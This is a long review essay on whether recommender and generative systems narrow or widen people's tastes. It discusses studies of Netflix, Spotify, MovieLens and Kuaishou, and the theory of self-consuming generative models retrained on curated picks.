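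Targeting helped moderately popular titles the most. Hits appeal to so many people that it matters less whom Netflix recommends them to, and the audience for the most obscure titles may be too small to find. This matches the shift to the middle tail in the holdback, although the two studies come from the same company and share most of their authors. Under matrix factorization, selection, exposure and targeting were about equally important.

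The 41.9 percent depends partly on how the model works. The model gives a recommended title the same bonus for everyone, and in this type of model, a bonus adds more plays among people already fairly likely to watch. Targeting would therefore look important even if everyone were equally open to suggestion.

### Do generative recommenders continue the trend?

Many platforms are moving to generative recommenders, which pick existing items by generating their codes. Netflix has tested one that builds the entire home page, row by row and title by title. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this recommender raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24 percent over the existing one.

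Wang and colleagues deliberately keep some popularity bias in the model's training. The model learns from titles that people watched or abandoned, and also from random titles, which it treats as bad suggestions. An obscure title turns up far more often as a random bad suggestion than as a success, so the model learns to score it lower. Without this effect, an obscure title can get a high score by chance. A platform may therefore choose to keep some popularity bias even when it could remove it.

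They also trained a version with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the predicted value of the whole page. Pages became more diverse, although diversity wasn't part of the reward. A likely reason is that a fifth crime series adds little to a page that already has four. A system that scores each title separately can't take that into account. But this result comes from offline tests, and Netflix had not released that version when the paper came out.

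*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared generative recommenders with older ones over repeated rounds of feedback. Its simulation, RecLoop, used two generative models (TIGER and OneRec) and two older sequence models (SASRec and Mamba4Rec), with catalogues of office products and toys from Amazon. The users were language models given profiles based on real people's purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every user five items, the user chose one, and the recommender retrained on the choices.

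The range of categories shown to each user generally shrank under all four recommenders, but it shrank faster under the older two, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, than under the generative two, TIGER and OneRec. In one of the toy classifications, the range grew under OneRec. For office products, users' lists also became less alike under the generative models. In the last round, the average Jaccard index between two users' lists was 0.223 for SASRec, 0.138 for Mamba4Rec, 0.108 for TIGER and 0.064 for OneRec.

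Results were more mixed in the toy catalogue, where TIGER had the least overlap between users (0.014) but OneRec had the most (0.057). Concentration on popular items rose under every recommender in both catalogues. For toys, the generative models ended with higher Gini coefficients (0.970 and 0.916) than the older ones (0.907 and 0.760). So in this simulation, generative recommenders usually preserved more variety for each user but did not reliably spread attention over more products.

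The simulation also shows narrowing in the codes. An item's first code is a bit like a section of a shop, and later codes lead to a particular shelf. TIGER's ten most common first codes for office products covered 27.0 percent of its recommendations at the start and 86.6 percent by the last round. The later codes still varied.

These results are useful for comparing algorithms but are weak evidence about how people behave. Yang and colleagues didn't check how closely their artificial users' choices matched those of real people, and they ran each set-up only once, so they can't show how much the results would vary by chance. The artificial users also had to choose one of five items every time, whereas a real person who is tired of the suggestions can search for something else or leave.

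*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more pessimistic results. In tests of three leading generative recommenders, items from the most popular fifth of the catalogue made up more than 97 percent of the recommendations. The paper attributes this to training, which raises the probability of the correct next code and lowers the others. The codes of unpopular items are rarely correct, so training mostly lowers their probability. Because the model generates an item's codes one after another, the disadvantage can multiply at each step. If training makes a popular item's code 1.5 times too likely at each of three steps, the item ends up about 3.4 times too likely overall.

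The two papers also seem to disagree about the effect of model size. In Yang and colleagues' RecLoop, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) still used 233 of its 256 possible third codes for toys after 15 rounds, while one with 0.5 billion used only 70. Yin and colleagues enlarged a different model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and its popularity bias didn't go away. But they measured how well the model predicted popular and unpopular items, while Yang and colleagues counted the codes in use. A large model can use many codes and still predict popular items much better than unpopular ones. Yin and colleagues substantially reduced the bias by changing the codes and the training, which made the model slightly less accurate. A larger or newer model may therefore need such changes before it spreads attention more widely.

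### Which songs get made

All of these studies treat the catalogue as fixed. But if labels adapt their songs to the recommender, as Chayka fears, people could sample the catalogue widely and still find less variety in it. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) estimates this effect for Spotify. It uses listening data from 2018 to model which songs people play, and then uses the model to predict which of 749 songs that reached Spotify's Top 200 that year would still have earned back their costs under a different recommender.

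With random recommendations, 248 of the songs would have lost money, and listeners would have been 1.9 percent worse off by the model's measure. Recommendations based only on popularity would have made a few hits very profitable, but 452 songs would have lost money, and listeners would have been 5.3 percent worse off. Personalization therefore appears to help more songs succeed, much as better recommendations helped moderately popular titles on Netflix.

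Schnidman also concludes that recommenders have reduced the overall variety of music, but the simulation gives little support for this. The songs that stayed profitable under random recommendations were 8 seconds longer than those that didn't, but removing the unprofitable ones would raise the average length of the whole set by only about 3 seconds. A test of the full range of lengths found no significant difference. The difference in tempo was much larger, at 140 beats per minute for the profitable songs and 94 for the others. So Spotify's actual recommender seems to have kept slower songs viable, which would make successful music more varied in tempo.

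The model can only remove songs from the 749 that labels released, so it can't show what musicians would have recorded if Spotify had worked differently, which is Chayka's main complaint. Schnidman also had no direct record of how Spotify ranked songs and inferred the recommender's preferences from which songs people finished. The song and listener characteristics used in the study explain less than 1 percent of the variation.

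Over a longer period, songs on Billboard's Hot 100 did get shorter. Schnidman links the arrival of streaming and recommenders to a drop of about 40 seconds in average length between 2010 and 2018. Music executives have said they changed what they release to suit the recommender. But Spotify also pays for any play longer than 30 seconds, so a label can earn more per hour of listening from short songs even if no algorithm favours them. Comparing two services that recommend in similar ways, one paying by the minute and the other by the play, would help separate the two causes.

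## Do the effects last, and do people's likings change?

Most experiments have run for two weeks to two months and counted what people played, watched or bought. Taste probably changes more slowly than that. Some listening and rating records cover a year or more, but the people in them chose how much to rely on recommendations, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start. A few smaller studies have asked people how they feel about unfamiliar music after weeks of hearing it.

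### Recommended and self-chosen listening

Anderson and colleagues analysed the largest record, about 70 billion Spotify plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. They split each paying subscriber's plays into "organic" listening (searches, the person's own library, and playlists made by other users) and "programmed" listening (personalized playlists, editorial playlists, and radio stations that an algorithm builds from one song). For each kind, they computed a generalist-specialist score, which is higher when the songs are more similar to one another. For the vast majority of people, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening.

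Anderson and colleagues caution that the algorithm may not be causing this. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for music on their own when they want a change. For example, someone who starts a radio station from a Nina Simone song is asking for similar songs.

The score also tends to be higher when there are few plays. A single play always scores 1, because a song matches its own average. Two completely different songs give a score of 0.71, and four give 0.5. If people had fewer programmed plays than organic ones, that difference accounts for some of the gap, and the paper describes no correction for it.

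Even a real gap wouldn't show that recommendations made anyone's listening narrower overall. Suppose a woman's library contains metal and folk, and a radio station plays her only soul. Her programmed listening is narrower than her organic listening, but she now hears three genres instead of two.

"Programmed" is also a mixed category, since human editors choose some of the playlists. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of streaming histories, separates editorial from algorithmic recommendations and finds that they can have opposite effects on the variety of listening, depending strongly on the type of user. It also finds that French radio stations were generally more repetitive than the streaming users, but often played more songs by less popular artists. So replacing an algorithm with human programmers could expose listeners to more songs by less popular artists while also making their listening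 more repetitive.

### A year on Spotify

The variety in a person's listening is fairly stable. Diversity scores a year apart correlate at 0.56, compared with 0.72 for consecutive months. If measurement noise alone keeps the consecutive-month correlation below 1, the underlying correlation over the year is about 0.56/0.72, or 0.78. Anderson and colleagues call musical diversity an inherent trait, but these people used the same app all year, so a steady influence from the app could also explain the stability.

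Some people's listening did change. Anderson and colleagues compared users whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 with those whose listening became less varied. The first group played relatively more from their own collections and playlists, and relatively less from radio, editorial playlists and charts.

Recommendations may have been limiting the variety of these people's listening. Another possibility is that a new interest in music both widened their listening and reduced the share that came from recommendations. Someone who makes a friend with a huge record collection, for example, might start searching for new artists herself. To tell the two explanations apart, Spotify would have to make recommendations less prominent for a random group and see whether their listening became more varied.

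The same problem affects the paper's most striking figures, which concern which users stay and which start paying. Among the least active subscribers, specialists were 30 percentage points more likely than the average subscriber to have left a year later, while generalists were only 5 points more likely. Among highly active subscribers, specialists were 3 points more likely to leave than average and generalists 7 points less likely. Among the most active users of the free version, extreme generalists were 38 points more likely than average to start paying, and extreme specialists 3 points more likely.

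These comparisons hold the amount of listening roughly constant, so the difference isn't simply that varied listeners listen more. But varied listeners may also be more devoted to music, and would have kept their subscriptions anyway. If so, pushing specialists towards variety wouldn't keep them subscribed, and might annoy them.

Some evidence suggests that specialists respond well to narrow recommendations. In a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, Anderson and colleagues changed the order of songs in decade-themed playlists. Ranking songs by similarity to the listener's taste, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26 percent among specialists and 10 percent among generalists. A platform that judges recommendations by a week of plays will therefore see larger gains from similarity among people whose listening is already narrow. The experiment didn't measure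 whether their listening then became even narrower.

### Film watchers who follow recommendations

On MovieLens, following recommendations was associated with less narrowing. According to Nguyen's (2014) account of the research, the team divided each user's ratings into consecutive blocks of ten. They left out the first fifteen ratings, which MovieLens prompts new users to give so it can learn their preferences, and those from the next three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They used the tag genome, which describes each film's content through tags, to measure how similar the films in a block were.

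Nguyen and Hui and their co-authors compared MovieLens users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks ("followers") with those who never took any ("ignorers"). On average, the films that users rated became more alike over time, but the followers' range narrowed less than the ignorers'. The films that MovieLens recommended also became more alike, though the researchers describe this narrowing as slight. They also report that followers rated films more positively.

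Nguyen concludes that preferences naturally narrow as they develop and that recommenders can help counteract this narrowing. Aridor and colleagues built their model to explain this pattern.

But people sorted themselves into the two groups. Followers may have been more curious, in which case they would have kept a wider range even on a site with no recommendations. Ignorers may also have had shorter histories, because accepting a single recommendation disqualifies someone, and a person with forty blocks has many more chances to accept one than a person with three. And if ignorers started with a wider range than followers, their range had more room to narrow.

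Self-selection could also explain why the Spotify and MovieLens findings seem to conflict. People who want variety on Spotify can easily search for it, so its recommendations may be used mostly by people who prefer more of the same or are in the mood for it. MovieLens exists to recommend films, so people who want variety might well use its recommendations to find it.

### When people start streaming

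Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) deal with self-selection more thoroughly in *Changing Their Tune*. They used records from a service that tracks what its members play across many apps and devices, and studied 448 people who started using Spotify in 2014 or 2015. They matched each one with a similar person who didn't, based on twelve weeks of earlier listening, demographics and the period for which records existed, then compared how much each group's listening changed.

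| Change after starting to use Spotify | First two weeks | Weeks 2 to 24 | Week 25 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played per week, on all platforms | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists per week | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different genres per week | +43% | +23% | +22% |
| New artists as a share of all artists heard | +14 points | +4.5 points | +3.2 points |

The initial burst faded quickly, but listening was still clearly more varied after six months to a year. This was partly because people listened more, but they also spread their plays more evenly. The average weekly HHI across artists fell from 0.20 to about 0.165, equivalent to the effective number of artists rising from 5 to about 6.

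The records also give indirect evidence about liking. Before they started using Spotify, people played 60 percent of their newly discovered artists more than once. In the long run this share fell by 4 percentage points, so the average discovery was a slightly worse match. But the best new songs did better. Datta and colleagues divided the plays of a person's top new song over the next eight weeks by the plays of their top song overall, and this ratio rose by 0.049 in the long run. They found no similar lasting gain for artists. People seem to have tried more music they didn't care for, but also found a few songs they played a lot.

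New artists' share rose most among people whose earlier listening had been concentrated on a few artists. It rose by about 5.1 percentage points for those above the median in concentration, compared with 2.1 for those below it. This suggests that many people had listened narrowly because of the price of trying music, and not because they were especially attached to a narrow range.

The matching seems to have worked well. When Datta and colleagues pretended that people had adopted Spotify earlier than they did, they found no effect on any of their 22 measures. But matching can't account for a change that arrives at the same time as the subscription. For example, a student who moves in with three musicians may join Spotify that month because she wants to hear new bands. The sample is also unusual, since its members cared enough about music to log all their listening, and the adopters were 22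 years old on average.

This evidence is mainly about access and less about personalization. The data end on August 1, 2015, 12 days after Spotify launched Discover Weekly, its best-known personalized playlist. For most of these people, the change was that another song no longer cost extra. Someone who once had to buy an opera album could now try one for free. So people on a modern streaming service may listen more widely than they did when they bought music, even if its recommendations make their listening narrower than it would be without them.

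Streaming also affects how much listeners have in common, but people who play more artists tend to overlap more by chance alone. If two people each play 10 artists at random from a catalogue of 100, they share one on average, and their Jaccard index is about 0.05. If each plays 20, they share four on average, and the index rises to about 0.11. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) finds that Spotify increases expected similarity by expanding what each person listens to. After adjusting for this expansion, adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike. The effects grew over time and were stronger for heavy users.

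### Getting older

People age over the course of a long-term listening record, and age is related to listening with or without algorithms. Neuroscience News reports on a study of LFM-2b, a dataset of many years of listening records that includes users' ages. Younger users tended to listen broadly to contemporary popular music, while older users had more elaborate and personal habits. If people's tastes become more individual with age anyway, a platform's users will grow less alike over ten years even if its recommendations have no effect.

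Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users aged 45 and over had less varied organic listening than users aged 18 to 24, but more varied programmed listening. Recommendations could therefore look better as a platform's users age, simply because their own choices become narrower.

Comparing age groups at one moment can confuse the effects of age with those of generation. People who were 50 in 2019 learned to love music from radio and records, and today's 20-year-olds may never listen as they do, even at 50. Following the same people for decades would solve that problem, but the apps would change in that time too. Mok, Way and colleagues note in *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* that research on exploration over the life cycle is often inconsistent. They also distinguish between discovering entirely new music and refreshing one's listening habits. This matters for claims about ageing,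 because a man of 60 who rotates through a large record collection may vary his listening a great deal without discovering anything new.

### Four weeks of electronic music

All these records show what people played. To study attitudes, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who listened to music for over an hour a day but weren't keen followers of electronic music. For four weeks, participants received a three-minute mix every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned half to hear a different genre of electronic music each day and half to hear only trance, while keeping the groups balanced on their initial attitudes and familiarity with the music. Everyone then had four weeks without mixes.

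Participants rated how often they would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music, on a scale from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). Openness rose slightly by the end of the mixes, but a month later the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups didn't differ significantly.

There are three reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this result. The twenty three-minute mixes totaled one hour of music, about as much as participants normally heard in a day. The median participant started with a score of 4, which left little room to rise. The study also had no comparison group that went without electronic music, so the small increase might have come from taking part in a study and answering the same questions repeatedly.

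Other measures of attitude gave different results. In a reaction-time test, where people sort pleasant words, unpleasant words and genre names as fast as they can, participants' associations with electronic music moved slightly from positive towards neutral. But in a survey at the end of the study, participants rated their current appreciation of electronic music at 3.67 out of 5 and remembered it as 3.07 beforehand. On its own, the survey would suggest a sizeable growth in appreciation. Some of that growth may be real, but people who have just spent weeks with a genre have reason to think it changed them.

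Variety did clearly make participants more curious. After each mix, they could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In the median session, 15 people in the varied group did so, and 9 in the trance group. Some opened the playlist even after a mix they disliked. The varied group also seemed to like its mixes somewhat less, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. A platform optimizing for ratings might therefore choose trance every day, while one optimizing for exploration would choose the varied mixes.

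In both groups, people gave higher ratings to sessions that sounded more familiar, with correlations of 0.72 for trance and 0.55 for the varied mixes. This fits the rising part of the familiarity curve in Knight's model. But well-known songs may be well known because they are easy to like, so the correlations don't show that repetition made anyone like them more.

### Six weeks with a chosen genre

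Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, let people choose a genre to explore from a list of thirteen, with the genres furthest from their current taste at the top. The tool then saved a playlist from the chosen genre to their Spotify account. Half started with songs typical of the genre, and the other half with songs from it that resembled what they already liked. In later sessions they could move a slider between the two. The analysis includes 338 people who completed at least two sessions, of whom 251 completed all four over six weeks.

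By the last session, participants' most-played tracks on Spotify had moved closer to the chosen genre. The distance, based on four audio features such as energy and danceability, fell by 0.034, a small change but too consistent to be chance. The shift was larger among people who used Spotify less often, as one would expect if the new playlist made up more of their listening.

The study had no group without the tool, so the shift might have happened anyway. People chose a genre because they were curious about it, and some would presumably have explored it on their own. Many also picked genres far from their recent listening. Recent listening fluctuates, so someone who has been unusually far from jazz lately will probably be a little closer to it six weeks later.

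The two starting playlists give better evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. People who started with typical songs moved further towards the genre than people who started with personalized ones, so less personalization at the start probably did lead to more movement in what people played. The first playlist also influenced where people set the slider a week later, but that effect had faded by the later sessions.

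Participants' listening shifted towards the genre, but the evidence that they came to like it more is weak. The study asked them to listen to the playlists, and those plays could count towards their top tracks. They found later playlists more personalized and more helpful, but not more satisfying. The share who played a playlist at least twice fell from 86 percent for the first one to 55 percent for the third, which could reflect boredom with the genre or with the study.

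### What a study of taste would need

A convincing study would randomly assign people to different recommenders, so that curious people didn't end up mostly in one group. One group could keep its usual personalized recommendations, a second could get personalized recommendations chosen to cover more genres, and a third could get the same list as everyone else. Random assignment would also account for ageing, since all three groups would get older at the same rate.

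The study should run for at least a year. In Datta and colleagues' records, the increase in the number of artists people heard halved after the first two weeks, so a two-week study would have overstated the lasting increase. A short study could also miss changes in taste that develop slowly. At the end, everyone should switch to the same recommender for a few months to show whether any difference between the groups lasts.

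Researchers need to measure liking separately, outside the platform. Before the study and every few months during it, they could play people short, unlabelled clips and ask them to rate their enjoyment of each on a fixed scale. The clips should include genres that a person's recommender has stopped offering. If a metal fan's rating of metal fell, the other groups' ratings would show whether everyone was tiring of metal that year. Researchers could also offer people a free concert ticket in a genre of their choice, since people are less likely to choose just to please the researcher when they will get what they pick.

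Such a study would have to be larger than those above, though small by a platform's standards. Porcaro and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation under a lenient test. An 80 percent chance of detecting a tenth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5 percent threshold, requires about 1,570 people per group. If half of them drop out over the year, the study has to start with about 3,100 per group.

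Researchers would also have to keep testing people who cancel their subscriptions. On Spotify, specialists left more often than generalists. If a recommender made some people's taste so narrow that they got bored and quit, a study that tested only the remaining subscribers would find that taste had broadened.

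## What changes when a system makes items instead of choosing them?

Every recommender in the studies above picked from works that already existed. If nobody had recorded the song that would suit a listener best, the system could only offer something close to it. A system that generates music for each listener can make that song. The closer fit will often be an improvement, but slightly imperfect recommendations may help keep people's tastes changing.

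### From a profile to a new item

*Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for text, images, audio and video. The system first builds a profile of a person from sources such as their age, clicks, purchases or writing. The profile may be a list of numbers or a summary in words. A generator then makes an item based on the profile, which is either included in the prompt or fed into components that developers have added to the generator. Developers can also tune the generator with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output. The paper lists high quality, adherence to the person's instructions and fit with their preferences as the three aims for the result, but does not list variety.

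A system can learn the profile by watching people choose. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) assume that a person who sees several images picks image j with probability

P(j) = exp(θ·φⱼ) / Σₖ exp(θ·φₖ)

Here φⱼ is a vector describing image j, θ is a vector for the person's taste, and the sum runs over all the images on offer. If one image scores 2 and the other 1, the person picks the first about 73 percent of the time. After enough choices, the system can estimate θ and use it to score new candidates. Schacht and colleagues' system chooses the comparisons that are most informative about θ, so it needs fewer than one that picks them at random. They tested it on artificial users, including a language model standing in for a person, and they treat taste as fixed.

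Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, uses the whole cycle in advertising. *Recommendation as Generation* describes its system, in which a generative recommender predicts separate codes for the subject and style a viewer would like to see next. A language model turns the codes into a shot-by-shot script, and AI agents plan the pictures, sound and effects. Training rewards the system mainly for actual and predicted clicks, likes and purchases, and penalizes it if a video falls below a threshold for quality or for fit with the predicted interest. The system then uses viewers' responses to make later predictions.

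Predicting the codes takes about a tenth of a second, but making the video takes about three minutes, so Kuaishou makes videos ahead of time and stores them by code. A viewer whose codes match a stored video gets that video, and other viewers get the nearest match while theirs waits in a queue. Many people can end up with the same "personalized" video. Hou and colleagues observe that the boundary between selecting and creating is blurring. Kuaishou's system is a good example because it makes a video once and then recommends it like any other.

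Ad revenue rose by 1.87 percent compared with Kuaishou's existing generative recommender. Nearly half of that gain came from better codes, which raised revenue by 0.90 percent before any generated videos were added. The test shows that the approach is commercially workable, but it did not measure the variety of what people watched.

### Asking for an item or being given one

Unlike Kuaishou's viewers, who don't ask for anything, people using prompted generation describe what they want. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the photo libraries Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, where a customer can generate a custom image instead of buying a photographer's.

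A prompt lets people depart from their own history. Someone who has played nothing but metal for ten years can ask for a Welsh lullaby with a harp, and the request takes effect at once. Prompts are also better evidence of taste than clicks, because people write them before they see what the system offers. But nobody can ask for a style they have never heard of. Many people also won't bother to ask, including the lean-back listeners Seaver heard about in the music industry, who don't even want to search.

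Unprompted generation suits those listeners, and in principle it could introduce them to styles they couldn't have named. Whether it does depends on what the system is rewarded for. A system rewarded for the next click has the same reason to stick to familiar styles as a recommender with a catalogue, and far more ways to do it. *NextAds* (2026) proposes video advertisements that change between viewings in response to feedback while continuing a story. Such a system could keep adjusting an advert that people skip until they stopped skipping it, where a recommender could only stop showing it.

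Many products combine generation with choice. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, generates four pictures from a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The prompt fixes the subject, but the choice can reveal preferences the user didn't put into words.

### What a shared catalogue supplies by accident

A recommender that chooses from a catalogue almost always offers something slightly different from what a person wants. A listener who wants slow, sad piano music may get a slow, sad piece that also has a cello in it, and find that she likes the cello. Gaps in the catalogue add variety by accident, as people's own mistakes did in the simulation by Anwar and colleagues. A generator can remove this source of variety by making the piece without the cello.

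Most works in a catalogue also exist for reasons unrelated to the person receiving them. A songwriter may have wanted to mourn a brother, or a director to settle an argument about a war. The audience has to make some effort to understand what mattered to the artist, and for many people this is much of the point of art. A generator built only to please one listener has no concerns of its own for her to understand. It can imitate an elegy for a stranger's brother if she responds to that, but it will set the elegy's sadness and length by her response.

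When a system chooses from existing works, other people know those works too. A teenager can recommend an album to a friend, argue about it and discover that the friend has heard something better. Sunstein worried about losing shared experiences of this kind. If each listener's songs are made only for her, she has to play one to her friends before they can discuss it, and they have no reason to have an opinion about the rest.

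Finally, catalogues run out. Nick Drake finished three albums, so a fan who wants more soon has to try another singer. A generator could supply a new album in his style every morning, and the fan would never have to look elsewhere.

Generation can remove all four, but it doesn't have to. Kuaishou's stored videos reach many viewers, people can share what they generate, and designers can build misses back in. These accidents also aren't always valuable, since someone who wants quiet music to fall asleep to doesn't want an unexpected cello.

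### What generation can add

Some tastes are too rare to serve profitably. If recording an album costs $20,000 and only 300 people in the world want doom metal in Welsh, no business will record it, but a generator could make it for just one of them. This would help people whom better recommendation seems to leave behind, since the least popular half of Netflix's catalogue gained almost nothing when the recommender improved.

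However, the shortage of data that makes a recommender miss obscure works also affects a generator. In Luo and colleagues' model, a person has to put more effort into prompting when the training data contains nothing close to their taste. The fan of Welsh doom metal may have to describe it at length and discard many attempts. A system that generates without prompts might never detect that taste.

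A generator can also make items that bridge styles. A jazz listener who dislikes opera might enjoy a jazz ballad with an operatic voice, then an aria with a double bass, and eventually the same aria without the bass. A recommender can do this only if musicians have already recorded the intermediate pieces, while a generator can make as many as the listener needs.

### Frozen taste and drifting taste

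A generator's small habits can have large effects in a model of changing taste by Dean and Morgenstern. Dean and Morgenstern didn't apply the model to generated items, so the calculations below are illustrations, not results from their paper. As before, p is the person's taste, q is the item, and each item moves taste to p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1.

Suppose a generator makes exactly what a person likes, so q = p. The person's liking for the item, p·q, is then 1, the highest possible value, and taste before rescaling becomes p + ηp. This points in the same direction as p, so rescaling returns it to p. Everyone therefore keeps the taste they had when the generator arrived, however many items they consume, and differences between people persist.

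Now suppose the generator has a house style g, and each item leans slightly towards it. The person's taste starts at p = (1, 0), the house style is g = (0, 1), and each item is 0.8p + 0.2g, rescaled to length 1. The first item is (0.97, 0.24). With η = 0.5, taste moves to (1.47, 0.12), a turn of about 4.6 degrees. The generator makes the next item from the new taste, again leaning towards g.

| Items consumed | Turn from the original taste | Liking for the next item | Liking for the original style | Liking for the house style |
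|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 4.6° | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 40° | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 64° | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

After twelve items the person's taste is closer to the house style than to where it began. Everyone else's taste also drifts to g, unless it starts as the exact opposite of g. A smaller lean slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. With 2 percent of g in each item instead of 20 percent, the first turn is about 0.4 degrees.

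The person likes every item almost as much as possible throughout, and slightly more over time. A platform that checked ratings or skips would see a generator that fits its users very well and keeps improving, even as their tastes became more alike. It therefore couldn't use satisfaction to distinguish the frozen case from the drifting one. It would have to compare people's current tastes with their tastes at the start.

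The drift occurs only if items lean the same way for everyone. If one item leans towards folk and the next towards techno, the pulls largely cancel. A common lean could easily come from shared training data, or from a reward for quality that applies to all users alike, as Kuaishou's does. The drift also depends on people staying impressionable, but η might fall with age or experience. As in the original model, liking for the old style falls because of rescaling, so a real person might come to like the house style without liking the old one any less. The frozen case assumes that people never tire of a perfect match, but they would if Knight is right about boredom.

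The same arithmetic shows how a blend of two genres can act as a bridge between them. Let (1, 0) be jazz and (0, 1) opera. A jazz fan's liking for pure opera is 0, so playing it to her doesn't change her taste. Her liking for a blend at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8, and hearing it turns her taste by about 10 degrees, which raises her liking for pure opera to 0.18. She now has a way into four centuries of existing music. This is better than drift because bridges can lead different people to different places, and because she can carry on by herself when she gets there.

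Researchers could test which case is closer to the truth by taking the items a generator makes for many people, subtracting each person's estimated taste, and checking whether the remainders point in the same direction. They could then randomly assign people to receive either tailored items or works from a catalogue, and measure how much they like unfamiliar music before and after.

### Retraining on what people pick

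A house style can also grow over time, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, often after people have filtered it. For example, the pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge ended up in a public training set called JourneyDB. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens if this filtering and retraining continues for many rounds.

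In their model, a generator makes K items, a user picks one with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next generator trains on the picks. Rewards never change and have an upper limit, and each new generator reproduces its training data perfectly. When K is large, the share of output that consists of item x changes from one round to the next by

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

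where the average is over the generator's current output. Anything better than average gains share and anything worse loses it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) keeps rising towards its maximum and that its variance falls to zero. In the end, only the items with the highest reward remain.

Suppose a generator's output is 50 percent ballads, 30 percent jazz and 20 percent metal, and that ballads and jazz have a reward of 1 while metal has 0. Metal falls to 8.4 percent after one round and 0.2 percent after five, but there are still five ballads for every three jazz songs. The process removes differences in reward, so styles that tie for the top can coexist, although exact ties must be rare in practice.

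Mixing real works into the training data slows or stops the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the real data if generated items make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of options to pick from. With four options, as on Midjourney, more than three quarters of the training data would have to be real for this guarantee to hold.

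An experiment tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a program standing in for a user kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the class, some classes still grew at the expense of others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

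A single reward for each item can't represent an audience whose members disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random differences to what people pick. Training only on picks still leads to collapse, and the outcome is unstable because a tiny change in rewards can decide which of two nearly tied styles becomes the only one left. The generator settles at one stable mix if the share of reference data is above (K − 1)/K, the same threshold as in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem.

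But Zhao and colleagues draw the random part separately for each item on offer. A person in their model may prefer a metal song to a jazz song today, but nobody is consistently a metal fan. Consistent tastes matter a good deal. Suppose the generator offers each person four random songs, and 10 percent of listeners pick metal whenever they can while everyone else avoids it whenever they can. If metal starts at 10 percent of the output, a fan has a 34 percent chance of seeing any, so metal makes up 3.4 percent of the picks. In the following rounds it falls to 1.3 percent and then 0.5 percent, even though its fans choose it every time they see it. If 30 percent of listeners were fans, metal would settle at about 12 percent of the output. In this set-up, a rare style dies out whenever the share of fans multiplied by the number of options is below 1.

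Prompts would keep metal in the training data, because a fan who asks for it will pick from four metal songs. A generator that works from her profile would have much the same effect. These theorems therefore apply most directly to a generator's default style, which people get when neither a prompt nor a profile steers it away, and less directly to a system that tailors every item.

### When preferences move too

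Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let people's preferences change as the generator does. One vector w represents what users like, and an item's reward depends on how closely it matches w. After each round of retraining, the vector moves to

(1 − β)w + βm

where m is the average of the features in the generator's new output and β is the speed at which people adapt. In Dean and Morgenstern's model people move away from items they dislike, but here they move towards whatever the generator makes. All users also share one w, so the model can show a population becoming more uniform but can't show individuals becoming isolated.

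If the generator trains only on the items users pick, the system can settle on any single item, so that the generator makes nothing else and users' preferences match it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that this will happen if an item has a large enough head start in both output and preference. For categories with no features in common, the proof requires one of them to already make up more than seven eighths of the output.

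In the experiments, much smaller head starts were enough. Simulated users who began with a pure preference for airplanes pushed airplanes from about 10 percent of a CIFAR-10 generator's output to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, the output shifted to cats instead. Wei and colleagues also ran tests on short news texts. But preferences in the main experiment moved by only 1 percent a round, so more than 80 percent of the original preference remained at the end, and the collapse would have looked much the same with fixed preferences. The result confirms the earlier theory but is only weak evidence that changing preferences make things worse.

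With enough reference data, the generator and its users always settle at the same point, wherever they started. How much is enough in the proof depends on how sharply users distinguish between items. At the sharpness used in the experiments, the proof allows only about one generated item in ten billion, which is impractical. In the experiments themselves, the share of generated items could be much higher. With 90 percent real images, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever preference the users began with.

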